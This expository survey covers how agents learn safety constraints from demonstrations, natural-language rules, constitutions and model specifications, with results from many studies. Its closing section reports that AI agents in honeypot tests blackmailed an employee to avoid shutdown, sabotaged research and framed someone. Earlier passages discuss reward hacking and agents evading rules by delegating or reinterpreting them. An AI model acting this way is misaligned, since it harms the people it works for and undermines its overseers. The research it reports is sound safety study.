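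Learning constraints from demonstrations can teach an agent about points of no return without an engineer writing down the equations of motion. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the multi-task method this way to help build a function that can serve as a safety filter.

The disadvantage is that points of no return depend on the vehicle. The robot in the braking example needed 2 metres to stop, but one with brakes four times as strong needs half a metre from the same speed. If the second robot learns its constraint from the first, it will stay farther from a vase than it needs to. Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars, with about 200 demonstrations for each, and the less agile car produced a larger prohibited region around the same obstacle. They suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles that handle differently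 and keeping only the region that all of them avoid, which should lie closer to the obstacle.

### What safe demonstrations leave out

The proof also assumes that the experts together visit every safe state, which Qadri and colleagues consider difficult to guarantee in practice. A careful driver may always start braking 4 metres from the vase, even though 2 would be enough. Her recordings contain nothing from the stretch in between, so a learner can easily mistake her habit for a constraint.

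The recordings also contain no emergencies. If the robot misjudges its speed and is still moving at 2 metres per second when it is 2.5 metres from the vase, it can avoid hitting it by braking hard. But the driver never had to brake hard, so the robot has no example to follow. Her recordings don't show what a broken vase looks like either. A language model that learns only from transcripts of good behaviour may have a similar gap.

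One remedy is to add unsafe examples, but collecting them can be dangerous. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) generate them on a computer instead. Their program uses the safe demonstrations to learn how the robot moves. It then randomly changes the actions in a short stretch of a demonstration and predicts the altered version's reward, including an estimate of the reward still to come. If that is more than the expert earned, the program treats the altered version as unsafe.

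As with the two bridges, if the expert found the best permitted route, any route with a higher reward must break a constraint somewhere. In the room, the straight route's reward is 4 higher than that of the long way round, so it must cross a cell that is off limits. But this doesn't show which cell, and the training method spreads the blame over the whole altered stretch.

On four simulated mazes, the prohibited region the program learned overlapped with the true one by 0.71 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The main earlier method scored 0.43, even though it had extra data from policies that might have been unsafe. On five simulated robots, agents using the new constraints committed between 35% and 97% fewer violations than agents using the earlier method's constraints. For one walking robot, unsafe steps fell from 82 per thousand to 15.

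These are large gains, but the method finds a danger only if the expert could have gained more reward by ignoring it. If a hazard lies where no useful route goes, no higher-reward alternative crosses it, and the method misses it, just as Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed the diagonal move. The method also can't learn to avoid an aquarium from demonstrations in a house without one. Zhang and colleagues add that the predictions depend on how well the program has learned how the robot moves when it is off the demonstrated paths.

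A learner that prohibits whatever the demonstrations don't cover will be too cautious, and one that permits it may be unsafe. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, try to balance these risks. Their algorithm combines expected reward with an assessment of each state's safety, and it tolerates some potentially unsafe steps on promising routes. This may be sensible when the robot might scratch a table, but it is harder to defend when it might injure a sleeping cat.

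### Doing a task and showing it

All these methods assume that the demonstrator is just doing her task, but a teacher behaves differently. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) gives the example of someone teaching a beginner to cook chicken, who makes sure the beginner sees her wash her hands.

Their model of showing has three layers. A person doing a task under reward function R takes route j with probability P_doing(j | R), which is higher for better-paying routes. An observer uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the route to the reward function, which gives P_observing(R | j). A teacher anticipates this and favours routes that lead the observer to the right answer:

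$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

The number α measures how strongly a teacher favours routes that would make an observer more confident of the truth. Suppose two routes are equally long, one over white tiles, which everyone knows are safe, and one over orange tiles, which may be safe or may carry a penalty of 2. A person who is merely doing the task crosses orange half the time if it is safe and about 12% of the time if it carries the penalty. An observer who thought both possibilities equally likely would be 81% sure that orange is safe after seeing her cross it, but only 36% sure after seeing her take the white route. With α at 1, a teacher who wants to convey that orange is safe therefore crosses it 69% of the time.

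Ho and colleagues tested this with 58 people on a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who knew that a partner would learn from them crossed several safe colours and circled back, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the first group. A standard learning algorithm that made no allowance for teaching recovered the tile values more accurately from the second group's routes than from the first's.

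Deliberate showing therefore helps with one of the problems above. A teacher who walks through A on her way to the desk shows that A is harmless. She still can't safely demonstrate what happens when the vase breaks, and the learner still has to infer which tiles are dangerous from the ones she avoids.

### Showing compared with telling

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) compared demonstrations with written messages in a game. A learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects whose value depended on their shape and colour. After each of ten rounds, a teacher either sent messages or played the same round while the learner watched. Half the teachers could see the shapes and colours, while the others saw only how many points each object was worth. The table shows the average final scores of 164 pairs.

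| Form of teaching | Teacher sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only points |
|---|---|---|
| Written messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

Learners with no teacher also scored 59, so written messages barely helped when the teacher couldn't see what the learner saw. Such a teacher could write only things like "top left corner is the best", which was little help in the next round. Demonstrations worked about equally well whether or not the teacher could see the learner's view, because the learner could connect the teacher's choices to the shapes and colours on her screen. This matters for robots, whose cameras and sensors may not pick up what a person means by "the delicate one".

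But demonstrations conveyed less detail. When a teacher collects a pink circle, the learner can't tell whether the teacher chose it for its colour, its shape or both. Learners who had watched demonstrations tended to favour circles in general. Only those who received messages from a teacher with a full view gave pink circles in particular the right weight. A robot that sees someone avoid a glass vase likewise can't tell whether to avoid glass, vases or only glass vases.

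The teachers' own scores didn't count, so they could also have picked up a harmful object to show how much it lowered the score. But most played as well as they could, so their demonstrations mostly left out the danger. Sumers and colleagues found no clear teaching strategy in the rounds where teachers didn't play their best.

People already share a language when they play such a game, which could give language an unfair advantage. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, removed this advantage by training pairs of neural networks from scratch. The teacher network knew the value of each colour and shape. It could send either a message of up to ten symbols, whose meanings the pair had to invent, or two worked examples of a choice between three objects.

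Demonstrations did better than language on new sets of values when there were three colours and three shapes, but language did better with four or more of each, and its lead grew as the numbers rose. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the number of possible examples grows much faster than the number of facts to convey. Going from three to six of each raises the number of values from 6 to 12, but the number of possible three-object choices from 84 to 7,140. The teacher could send only two examples throughout, so more examples might have narrowed the gap. Examples that the teacher had learned to select also worked better than random ones.

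Neither experiment was about safety, but both are relevant to it. Demonstration works well for teaching a robot to avoid one kind of object, especially if the robot perceives the world differently from its teacher, but it works poorly for teaching a long list of exceptions.

### Written rules from good and bad examples

If demonstrations are easy to provide and sentences are more precise, a program might learn constraints from demonstrations and state them as sentences. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes a framework that aims to do this. It learns a reward and a set of constraints from examples of both good and bad behaviour, so the data at least includes the hazard. In one pair of examples, the good chatbot response correctly names Paris as the capital of France, while the bad one names Berlin and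 calls the user an idiot.

That pair also shows why bad examples don't remove the ambiguity. The bad answer is both false and rude, so a learner with only these two examples can't tell which fault made it bad. To separate the two faults, the learner would also need a polite but false answer and a rude but correct one.

Chua and colleagues ran their experiments in a five-by-five grid where the agent reads sentences such as "You are in room (2, 2)" and has to avoid a dangerous cell. The agent learns a table of the estimated probability that each action in each cell leads into danger. The table contains no written rules, and a reader could infer a general rule only by noticing where the high numbers are.

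Partway through training, a second cell became dangerous. The agent then broke the constraint an average of 1.5 times per episode, compared with 2.6 for an agent that had learned no constraint. But it had received new examples that covered the new danger, so this comparison measures how well it relearns rather than whether its old constraint carried over. The agent reached the goal safely in only 23% of episodes.

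A version built on DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, never entered a dangerous cell, but it succeeded only 20% of the time. Zero violations alone shows little, since an agent that stands still would also have none. The same model with a handwritten constraint succeeded 90% of the time, with fewer than one violation in ten episodes. On this evidence, the learned constraint was a poor substitute for the handwritten one.

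Gallego's experiment with one-bit warnings came closer to the stated aim because the agent wrote its rules in English, but it used a far more capable language model than DistilBERT.

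## The view that constraints should be stated in natural language

A designer who can put a constraint into words doesn't need to make an agent rediscover it from examples. Expressing "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water" in temporal logic took a corrected formula and a three-state monitor. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021) use the same sentence to argue for ordinary language in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*. People who share a house with a robot can write this sentence, though few could write the formula.

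Constraints written in natural language are also easier to change than constraints written in code. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of traffic rules such as "keep left unless overtaking", which differ between jurisdictions and change over time. Maintaining a handwritten cost function for every version would soon become infeasible.

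*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that whoever writes a cost function has to know every harmful object in the environment. A sentence can instead name a whole category, such as fragile things, and give the reason for the constraint, and a pretrained language model can already interpret the words.

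### HazardWorld

Yang and colleagues built HazardWorld, a set of simulated worlds in which every episode comes with a written rule. In the grid version, an agent collects a ball, a box and a key on a map scattered with lava, water and grass. It sees only a seven-by-seven patch of its surroundings. Online workers wrote 984 rules of three kinds:

- Budgetary rules limit how often the agent may enter a kind of terrain. One worker wrote about special shoes that can withstand lava up to five times.
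- Relational rules set a distance, such as "Water will hurt you if you are two steps or less from them."
- Sequential rules take effect after an event, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

The agent still faces a constrained Markov decision process, but the text now determines both the cost function and the budget.

One network, the interpreter, takes the rule and the agent's view as input. It outputs a mask, which is a grid with a 1 in each cell it predicts is forbidden and a 0 elsewhere, and a threshold, which is its estimate of how many visits the rule allows. A second network, the policy, takes the mask, the threshold and the view as input and chooses the action.

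For the rule about the shoes, a correct mask has a 1 in every visible lava cell, and the threshold is 5. Another grid tracks the budget by storing in each lava cell the number of steps on lava so far minus the threshold, which is −2 after three steps and 1 after six. For the rule about grass and water, the interpreter needs a memory, because the mask should stay empty until the agent has walked on grass and then mark the water.

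Yang and colleagues first trained the interpreter on the movements of an agent that moved at random, using the true cost function to supply the correct masks and thresholds. The policy then learned by trial and error, using costs from the interpreter's mask. The researchers tested the system on new maps and 197 held-out rules, and changed the value of the key from 3 to −3. The policy could adapt to the new rewards, but it received no true costs, and the interpreter stayed fixed.

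Across the grid and a harder version built on Safety Gym, the agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as the agents it was compared with, which committed up to 1.8 times as many violations. One of those agents received the same text but had no separate interpreter. On the new grid tasks, it broke the rules more often and usually earned little reward. That makes the elevenfold figure less impressive, but it also suggests that a network doesn't necessarily learn to use a sentence it receives as input. By adding the masks of several rules together, the agent with the interpreter also handled combinations of rules, although it had trained on one at a time.

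The held-out rules reworded constraints that the agent had already encountered, and the hazards were still lava, water and grass. The interpreter had also learned English only from rules like these. It could connect "lava" with certain cells because training had paired them, but it could not have interpreted a rule about acid.

### A cost from the similarity of two sentences

Lou and colleagues replaced the interpreter with pretrained language models, which had met far more English. Their method also does without the true cost function. It computes a cost at each step as follows:

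1. GPT-3.5 condenses the rule to a short statement of what it forbids.
2. A smaller language model turns this statement into an embedding h_c, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A program describes the agent's situation in words, using handwritten templates, and the smaller model turns the description into a second embedding, h_o.
4. The method measures the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the similarity is above a threshold T, the cost is 1:

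$$\hat c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(h_c, h_o) > T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold was 0.4 in the grid world and 0.55 for a simulated robot. Training then followed PPO-Lagrangian, using the predicted cost instead of the handwritten one.

In the grid world, the method caught 98% of violations, and 89.8% of the steps it flagged were real violations. On a map with a single winding path through lava, the agent broke its rule 3.2 times per episode with the condensing step and 6.8 times without it. In some tasks the agent committed fewer violations than agents trained on the true costs. Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms may explain this, since an agent that is penalized for risky but permitted steps becomes more cautious.

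However, a description of an agent's behaviour can resemble a rule even when the agent hasn't broken it. "The robot is passing a vase at a safe distance" resembles "do not touch the vase" because both are about a robot and a vase. Wang and colleagues, who extended the method to groups of agents, therefore added a small language model that checks whether the agent has broken the rule. If it has, the similarity determines the size of the cost. Otherwise, the cost is zero. Without this check, two simulated robots committed slightly fewer violations, 4.8 instead of 5.8, but their reward fell from 11.6 to 5.1 because they had become too cautious.

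### Scoring a whole trajectory

Some rules depend on everything the agent has done so far, so no single step breaks them by itself. In one example from *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the agent has 20 health points, loses some for every step on lava or grass, and is told not to die.

The translator compares the rule with the agent's whole history. One network turns the sequence of states and actions up to the current step into an embedding, and a pretrained language model does the same for the rule. The two networks train together on histories, each paired with a rule it breaks, so that the embeddings of matching pairs move closer and those of mismatched pairs move apart. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the translator reports a violation and sets the cost to 1. On a test set, it caught 98% of violations, but about one in five of its alarms was false.

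A cost that arrives only at the moment of violation doesn't show the agent which earlier steps led there. The translator therefore also assigns each earlier step a smaller cost, between 0 and 1, according to how far that step seems to contribute. It learns these costs by making them add up to a total that it predicts from the rule's text:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \hat c_t \approx \hat C(y)$$

Here T is the step at which the violation happens. The rule "After you touch lava, don't step on grass!" allows touching lava, but the translator gave a relatively high cost to steps where the agent touched lava, because stepping on grass then becomes a violation. Costs also rose slightly as the agent later approached the grass.

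Dong and colleagues tested the translator in a version of HazardWorld's grid and in a robot navigation task, using three constrained learning algorithms. Each episode ended at the first violation, so the figures below are the average probability of a violation.

| Task and algorithm | Handwritten cost | Full translator | Translator without costs for earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
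| Grid, CPPO-PID | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The full translator outperformed the handwritten cost in every row, with similar or higher reward. But much of its lead disappears in the last column, where the cost is applied only at the violation, as the handwritten cost was. The improvement seems to come largely from spreading the cost over more steps, not from interpreting the rule more accurately. A programmer who assigned costs to the earlier steps by hand might have got a similar result.

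The translator also worked without further training in a new environment, where a wall of lava with one gap divided the map. The agent committed about as few violations as one trained on the handwritten cost. The original grid also contained lava, though, so this tested a familiar hazard in a new layout.

### What survives the conversion to a cost

In all these systems, the policy receives the text as an input, either directly or as a mask, but the agent still learns from a scalar cost. Wang and colleagues' experiments help separate the effects of the text and the cost. In one task, agents that received the embedding of the rule but no cost committed 22.4 violations, while agents that also learned from costs computed from the text committed 5.8. When the researchers replaced the embedding with random numbers, violations rose to 34.5. The agents evidently needed both the cost and a meaningful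 embedding of the rule.

A constraint stated in natural language specifies what the agent should avoid, which a scalar cost alone does not. An agent that reads "avoid the cat" in one episode and "avoid the vase" in the next can learn to treat the two differently, even if both accidents have a cost of 1. A user can later give the agent a different sentence, and an observer can check the cost against the sentence.

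The reason for a rule tends to disappear when the rule is turned into a cost. Suppose one rule is "don't touch the vase, it's fragile" and another is "don't touch the vase, it's hot". Both forbid the same contact, so they lead to the same cost function and the same budget. In a room with no other fragile or hot objects, an agent would get no extra reward for learning the difference. The difference matters only later, when the agent encounters an aquarium, which is fragile, or a stove, which is hot.

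Some methods deliberately remove the reason for a rule. Lou and colleagues train their smaller language model to give two rules similar embeddings whenever they forbid the same objects or behaviour, so a rule against touching a vase would get a similar embedding whether the vase is fragile or hot. Wang and colleagues ask a language model to condense each rule and "remove extraneous modifiers". Dong and colleagues include the rule "The vase is very fragile, please don't touch it!" but class it as a limit on the number of touches.

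These methods also still require some programming from the designer. Yang and colleagues needed the true cost function to train their interpreter, and the other systems rely on handwritten templates to put events into words. If the template has no phrase for an aquarium, a rule about fragile things has nothing to match. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions are brittle when the observation format changes. *Reward-Zero* (2026) mentions the same weakness in rewards derived from language, along with hidden biases in the language models and the risk of reward hacking. An agent could learn to avoid situations the template describes as dangerous and also learn to cause damage that it describes badly.

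### Constitutional training and deliberative alignment

A chatbot doesn't need such templates, because its requests and answers are already text. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic introduced constitutional training, which uses a short list of principles written in plain English. It has two stages. In the first, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to one of the principles and rewrites it. It then trains on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model chooses the better of two answers according to a principle. Another model learns from many of these choices to score answers, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to get higher scores, so in this stage the principles reach the chatbot as a number.

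OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, also teaches the model the text of the rules. Researchers gave a reasoning model the relevant parts of a safety policy and had it reason through them before answering. A judge model selected the good responses. The researchers then trained the model on the reasoning and answers in these responses, with the policy removed from the prompt so that the model had to recall it. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with scores from a judge model that had access to the policy.

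Deliberative alignment still scores a model with a single number, but the trained model can apply the wording of a rule to a request that no score has covered. However, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the method as helpful but incomplete. A model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

### Rules and reasons in two current documents

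In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier constitution, essentially a list of principles, with a much fuller document that explains the reasons for its guidance. Anthropic believes these explanations make training more likely to produce good values. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company concluded that a model needs broad principles to exercise judgement in new situations, and it now reserves rigid rules for "hard constraints", which are absolute prohibitions. Anthropic also issues specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity, but InfoQ (2026) reports that they apply only where they don't conflict with the constitution.

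OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on authority. It gives each instruction a level, and higher levels override lower ones. The top level contains hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that neither developers nor users can override. Defaults, such as a preference for a certain tone, rank lower, and people can change them.

The Spec also gives reasons, but for a narrower purpose. Its opening section sets out OpenAI's goals, which help in interpreting ambiguous rules. OpenAI does not want the model to pursue benefiting humanity as its own goal. If models chose which instructions to obey according to what is good for society, the company would in effect be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them.

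The Spec lists considerations for grey areas. For side effects, these include avoiding irreversible actions, actions out of proportion to the task and bad surprises for people, weighed against finishing the job quickly and well. A robot that applied this list would have reason to go around the vase but still break eggs for an omelette.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

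In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Spec with the old one and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. He still sees the Spec as a set of principles for action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue, and he thinks the gap between the two documents may have grown. He also regrets that control of side effects has moved from the highest level to one that a user can explicitly override.

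The companies also use their documents differently. OpenAI writes the Spec mainly so that employees, users and the public can discuss how the model should behave. Anthropic uses its constitution to generate training data, according to The Decoder, so its explanations can influence the model more directly. Experiments have since begun to compare training on rules with training on reasons, to test whether such explanations help in unfamiliar situations.

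### Ambiguity and misreading

Advocates of formal specifications would object that a sentence can have several meanings. The two companies' documents contain many words whose meaning people dispute, such as "harm" and "care". Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict, and he complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons. Such examples don't show the model what to do in a hard case.

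Yuval Shany replies to a similar worry in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. He accepts that many parts of Claude's constitution offer broad principles instead of clear rules, but points to the definitions, worked examples, ranked priorities and hard constraints that guide their interpretation. OpenAI compares its Spec to a written constitution, which also needs rulings on particular cases. It argues that a vaguer instruction, such as "be helpful and safe", would leave all the difficult decisions to the model. Symbols such as "harm" in formal specifications also need interpretation.

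An agent can also misread a request that is clear to any person. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. A cost for deleting files would prevent this only if a designer had thought to include one, and it would also discourage deletions that the user wanted.

The written remedy is more general. An assistant that prefers reversible actions would move the files into a folder, where the user could still find them. Under the October 2026 Spec, the model should also check with people when they might not endorse their own request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative where necessary. But an assistant that is confident in its misreading won't notice that there is something to ask about.

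### Ignored rules and convenient interpretations

An agent can also understand a rule without following it. Wang and colleagues' comparison agents received the rule but were rewarded only for the task, so their training did not discourage them from breaking it. A language model can face a similar conflict if its training rewards finished tasks more reliably than it penalises broken rules. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the Spec, and that no training can cover every situation. It treats such contradictions as serious bugs.

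A written rule at least makes these failures easier to find. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples each. Newer models comply more often, although OpenAI notes that the comparison slightly favours them because it judges older models by more recent policies. These tests find violations after training, whereas a shield would block them as they happen.

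This also qualifies the claim that a designer can change a written rule without retraining. A developer can change an instruction in the prompt at once. But OpenAI says that training may lag behind changes to the Spec, so a new sentence there may not immediately change the model's behaviour.

Giving an agent reasons adds another risk, because it can use them to justify breaking a rule. Suppose the robot knows it must avoid the vase because the owner can't replace it. It then finds an identical vase for sale and concludes that the rule no longer applies. It may be right, but the owner may have had another, unstated reason, such as who gave her the vase. A robot given only the rule couldn't make this argument, but it might exploit a gap in the wording by asking a second robot to push the vase aside.

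The October 2026 Spec addresses both kinds of excuse. Under its rules, the model should follow the letter and spirit of its instructions, and should not get around a prohibition by delegating the act or doing it indirectly, or privately decide what a person "really" wants. Another rule, at the highest level, requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. Mowshowitz welcomes much of this but wonders why that rule mentions only side effects and not all effects. A model could use that gap as an excuse.

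Hard constraints are a firmer defence because the model isn't supposed to weigh them against anything else, however persuasive the argument. But they protect only what the people who wrote them thought to include, and they allow no exceptions, even when following a constraint would do more harm than breaking it.

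## Which constraints carry over to situations absent from training

What an agent learns in training can have gaps, just as a list of hard constraints can. A robot that has learned to keep clear of a vase may later find the vase on a different table, receive the rule in different words, come across an aquarium, or carry a dripping cup past an electrical socket. Researchers describe success in any of these cases as generalisation, but the demands on the robot are very different:

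| Test | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New layout | Where things are or how they look | SafeVLA's robot working under new lighting |
| New wording | The sentence that states a known rule | HazardWorld's 197 held-out rules |
| New instance | The object, within a known kind of hazard | An aquarium, after training on other fragile things |
| New kind | The sort of harm | Lava, after training on dirt and grass |

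*Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates how far a test can depart from training, using a network that learns to recognise forks. Someone could test it on familiar forks under new lighting, on a new fork of a similar design, or on a wooden fork with two tines seen from below through a glass table. Most evaluations of AI systems resemble the second test, in that they are only just out of distribution (different in kind from the training situations). Training a chatbot and hoping that its good behaviour extends to running the world is closer to the third.

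Whether a hazard is a new instance or a new kind also depends on how the designer described the constraint. An aquarium is a new kind of hazard if the cost function penalises only broken vases, but another instance of a known kind under SafeVLA's object cost. A broader description can therefore make a hard test easier before any learning takes place, and a fair comparison of channels has to account for how broadly the constraint was described.

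HazardWorld mainly tests new wordings, since its held-out rules rephrased constraints from training. An agent could pass by recognising that "stay off the lava" and "lava will burn you" call for the same mask. That ability would be useful to a household robot that takes instructions from several people, but passing the test doesn't show what the robot would do about a hazard that no training rule covered.

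### A safety filter that takes instructions

A safety filter built on reachability normally has a fixed failure set, so engineers must retrain or redesign it whenever the rule changes. Tabbara and colleagues trained a single filter that takes the rule as input, written as a sentence. A pretrained robot model called π0.5 converts the camera images, the sentence and the robot's joint positions into one list of numbers, which the filter uses to estimate how safe a proposed action is. The same scene can therefore have different safety values under "avoid the milk box" and "avoid the wine bottle". If the value is too low, the filter samples alternative actions and picks the acceptable one closest to the one originally proposed.

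Giving the sentence to the robot's main policy may not change the robot's actions, even if it seems simpler. Tabbara and colleagues found that written constraints could have little effect on the actions of current vision-language-action models. These models may fail to follow a safety instruction unlike any in their training data.

The researchers tested the filter on three simulated tasks. In the first, the robot puts a block in a goal area while avoiding one or two named objects, chosen from a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book. In the second, it wipes dirt off a table under the same kind of rule. In the third, it stacks coloured blocks in a set order, with an instruction for each step, such as "grasp the red cube". The unfiltered policy ignores the rules and, in the stacking task, always reaches for a wrong block first.

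The team also trained a specialised filter for each object or block and switched on those the rule required. The table gives results for 50 scenes per task when the filters used camera images as input.

| Measure | No filter | Specialised filters | General filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a block: runs with a collision | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Placing a block: task completed | 100% | 54% | 40% |
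| Wiping: runs with a collision | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| Wiping: dirt removed | 62% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Three blocks: correct order | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| Four blocks: correct order | 0% | 50% | 64% |

The general filter did better than the specialised ones at stacking. Tabbara and colleagues suggest this is because the stacking rules differ only in the block they name, so whatever the filter learns about one block helps with the others. The general filter did worse at wiping. Even when the filters received the exact positions of the objects from the simulator, the robot collided in 48% of wiping runs with the general filter and 18% with the specialised ones. With camera images instead, the robot using the general filter removed about a tenth as much dirt as before and still collided in nearly three quarters of wiping runs.

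A low collision rate could also come from a filter that keeps the robot away from everything. To rule this out, the researchers placed two objects in each scene and named only one in the rule. They steered the robot towards the forbidden object in one run and the permitted one in another. A filter that blocks every approach, or none, would produce the same contact rate for both objects, so the difference between the rates measures how well the filter applies the rule. They repeated the test with a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box, which were new to the filter.

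| Task and objects | Touched the forbidden object | Touched the permitted object | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a block, familiar objects | 26% | 74% | 48 points |
| Placing a block, new objects | 52% | 60% | 8 points |
| Wiping, familiar objects | 38% | 56% | 18 points |
| Wiping, new objects | 56% | 70% | 14 points |

Tabbara and colleagues describe the transfer as partial. That overstates it for placing a block, where the filter treated forbidden and permitted objects almost alike when both were new. For wiping, the filter intervened less often with new objects but kept most of its modest ability to tell forbidden objects from permitted ones.

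Stacking transferred better. When two of three blocks had new colours, the robot grasped the blocks in the correct order in 82% of runs, compared with 80% for familiar colours. With four blocks, new colours lowered the figure from 64% to 44%. The team then replaced two of the three cubes with cylinders in new colours, and the robot was right in 72% of runs. When the instruction wrongly called a cylinder a cube, the robot was right in 64%, presumably because it relied on the colour. When a cube and a cylinder had the same colour, so that only shape could identify the target, the robot was right in 62%.

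All of these are new instances of the only two forms of rule used to train the filter, "avoid" an object and "grasp" an object. The simulator turned both into distances. Rules that don't reduce to a distance would need a different measure of failure, and Tabbara and colleagues list transfer between types of constraint as an unsolved problem.

One possible solution is to use a vision-language model to judge whether a scene violates a rule. The team tested eleven such models on 500 images, half of which showed a violation. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, classified 75.8% of the images correctly but recognised only 56.4% of the violations. Two of the models labelled every image safe. A filter trained on judgements like these would learn to accept many violations, though newer models may do better.

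### A library of written rules

*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the safety rules outside the robot's planner, in a library called a constraint space. For each job, a small model selects the rules that apply, and a larger vision-language model takes them into account when planning. An engineer can add a rule to the library without retraining the planner. The hard part is selecting the right rules, because the library has 93 and only a few matter in any one scene.

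The selection works as follows. A vision-language model describes the scene in words. One network converts each rule into a point x, and another converts the task and scene into a direction w and an offset b, which together define a boundary. A rule applies if it lies on the positive side:

$$d = \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert} > 0$$

The real points have 512 coordinates, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose "keep liquids away from electronics" lies at (3, 1) and "point blades away from people" at (1, 3). For a robot moving a glass of water next to a laptop, the network might produce w = (1, −1) and b = −1. Only the rule about liquids applies, because it scores (3 − 1 − 1)/√2, or about 0.7, while the rule about blades scores about −2.1. If someone takes the laptop away, the network can move the boundary so that neither rule applies. Selecting rules by similarity of meaning is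 less precise, because a rule about liquids resembles any task involving a glass of water, even with no electronics nearby.

Wu and colleagues trained the selector on 50 tabletop scenes from homes, kitchens, offices and laboratories, and tested it on 50 new scenes with three tasks each. They compared it with a search that picked the same number of rules by similarity of meaning.

| Measure | Similarity search | Trained selector |
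|---|---|---|
| Share of the applicable rules that it found | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| Share of its chosen rules that applied | 26.1% | 40.2% |
| Tasks with exactly the right set of rules | 0% | 2.7% |

The trained selector was clearly better but still poor. If eight rules applied, it would find about three of them, and it chose exactly the right set for only four of the 150 tasks. It often failed to recognise when a rule it might already have encountered was relevant. The scenes and instructions were new, but the rules could be the same as in training, so unfamiliar rules can't explain most of this failure.

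A second component, a vision-language model called the Safety Inspector, catches some of these mistakes. It examines the image, the chosen rules and the plan, then either passes the plan or lists the rules that should have applied. After three failures, the robot calls for human help. On 30 new scenes, the largest version correctly decided whether to pass a plan 97.7% of the time and recovered 98.1% of the missing rules. When it correctly rejected a plan, its full correction matched the expected answer in 67.1% of cases. Here too, the rules may not have been new. A large pretrained model seems much better than the small selector at judging which rules matter, but the two tests used different scenes, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

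The system can also add rules to the library and retrain both components as it works. Wu and colleagues ran it on five batches of ten scenes, and people checked the final plans. The share of plans that were both safe and complete was 30%, 40%, 20%, 20% and 50% in successive batches. The difference between the first and last batches is only two plans, and the batches differed in difficulty.

The rules changed a physical robot's behavior. When asked to put a roll of tape on a shelf, it first moved a nearby pair of scissors into a brush pot. A planner without the rules would have started with the tape.

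### Transcripts and advice

A language model can face a new kind of hazard when it is given a new role. The safety training of Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted mostly of conversations in which the model had no tools. When researchers gave such models the role of an agent in a fictional company, with access to its email, some blackmailed an employee to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to gaps in what the safety training covered, and test several ways of filling them.

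In tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved at an average rate of 22% across three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because each gives the model a tempting opportunity to do harm.

Training the model on scenarios very similar to the test lowered the rate only to 15%. To build the training set, Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI agent had the chance to do something unethical to further its goal, and kept only those in which it declined.

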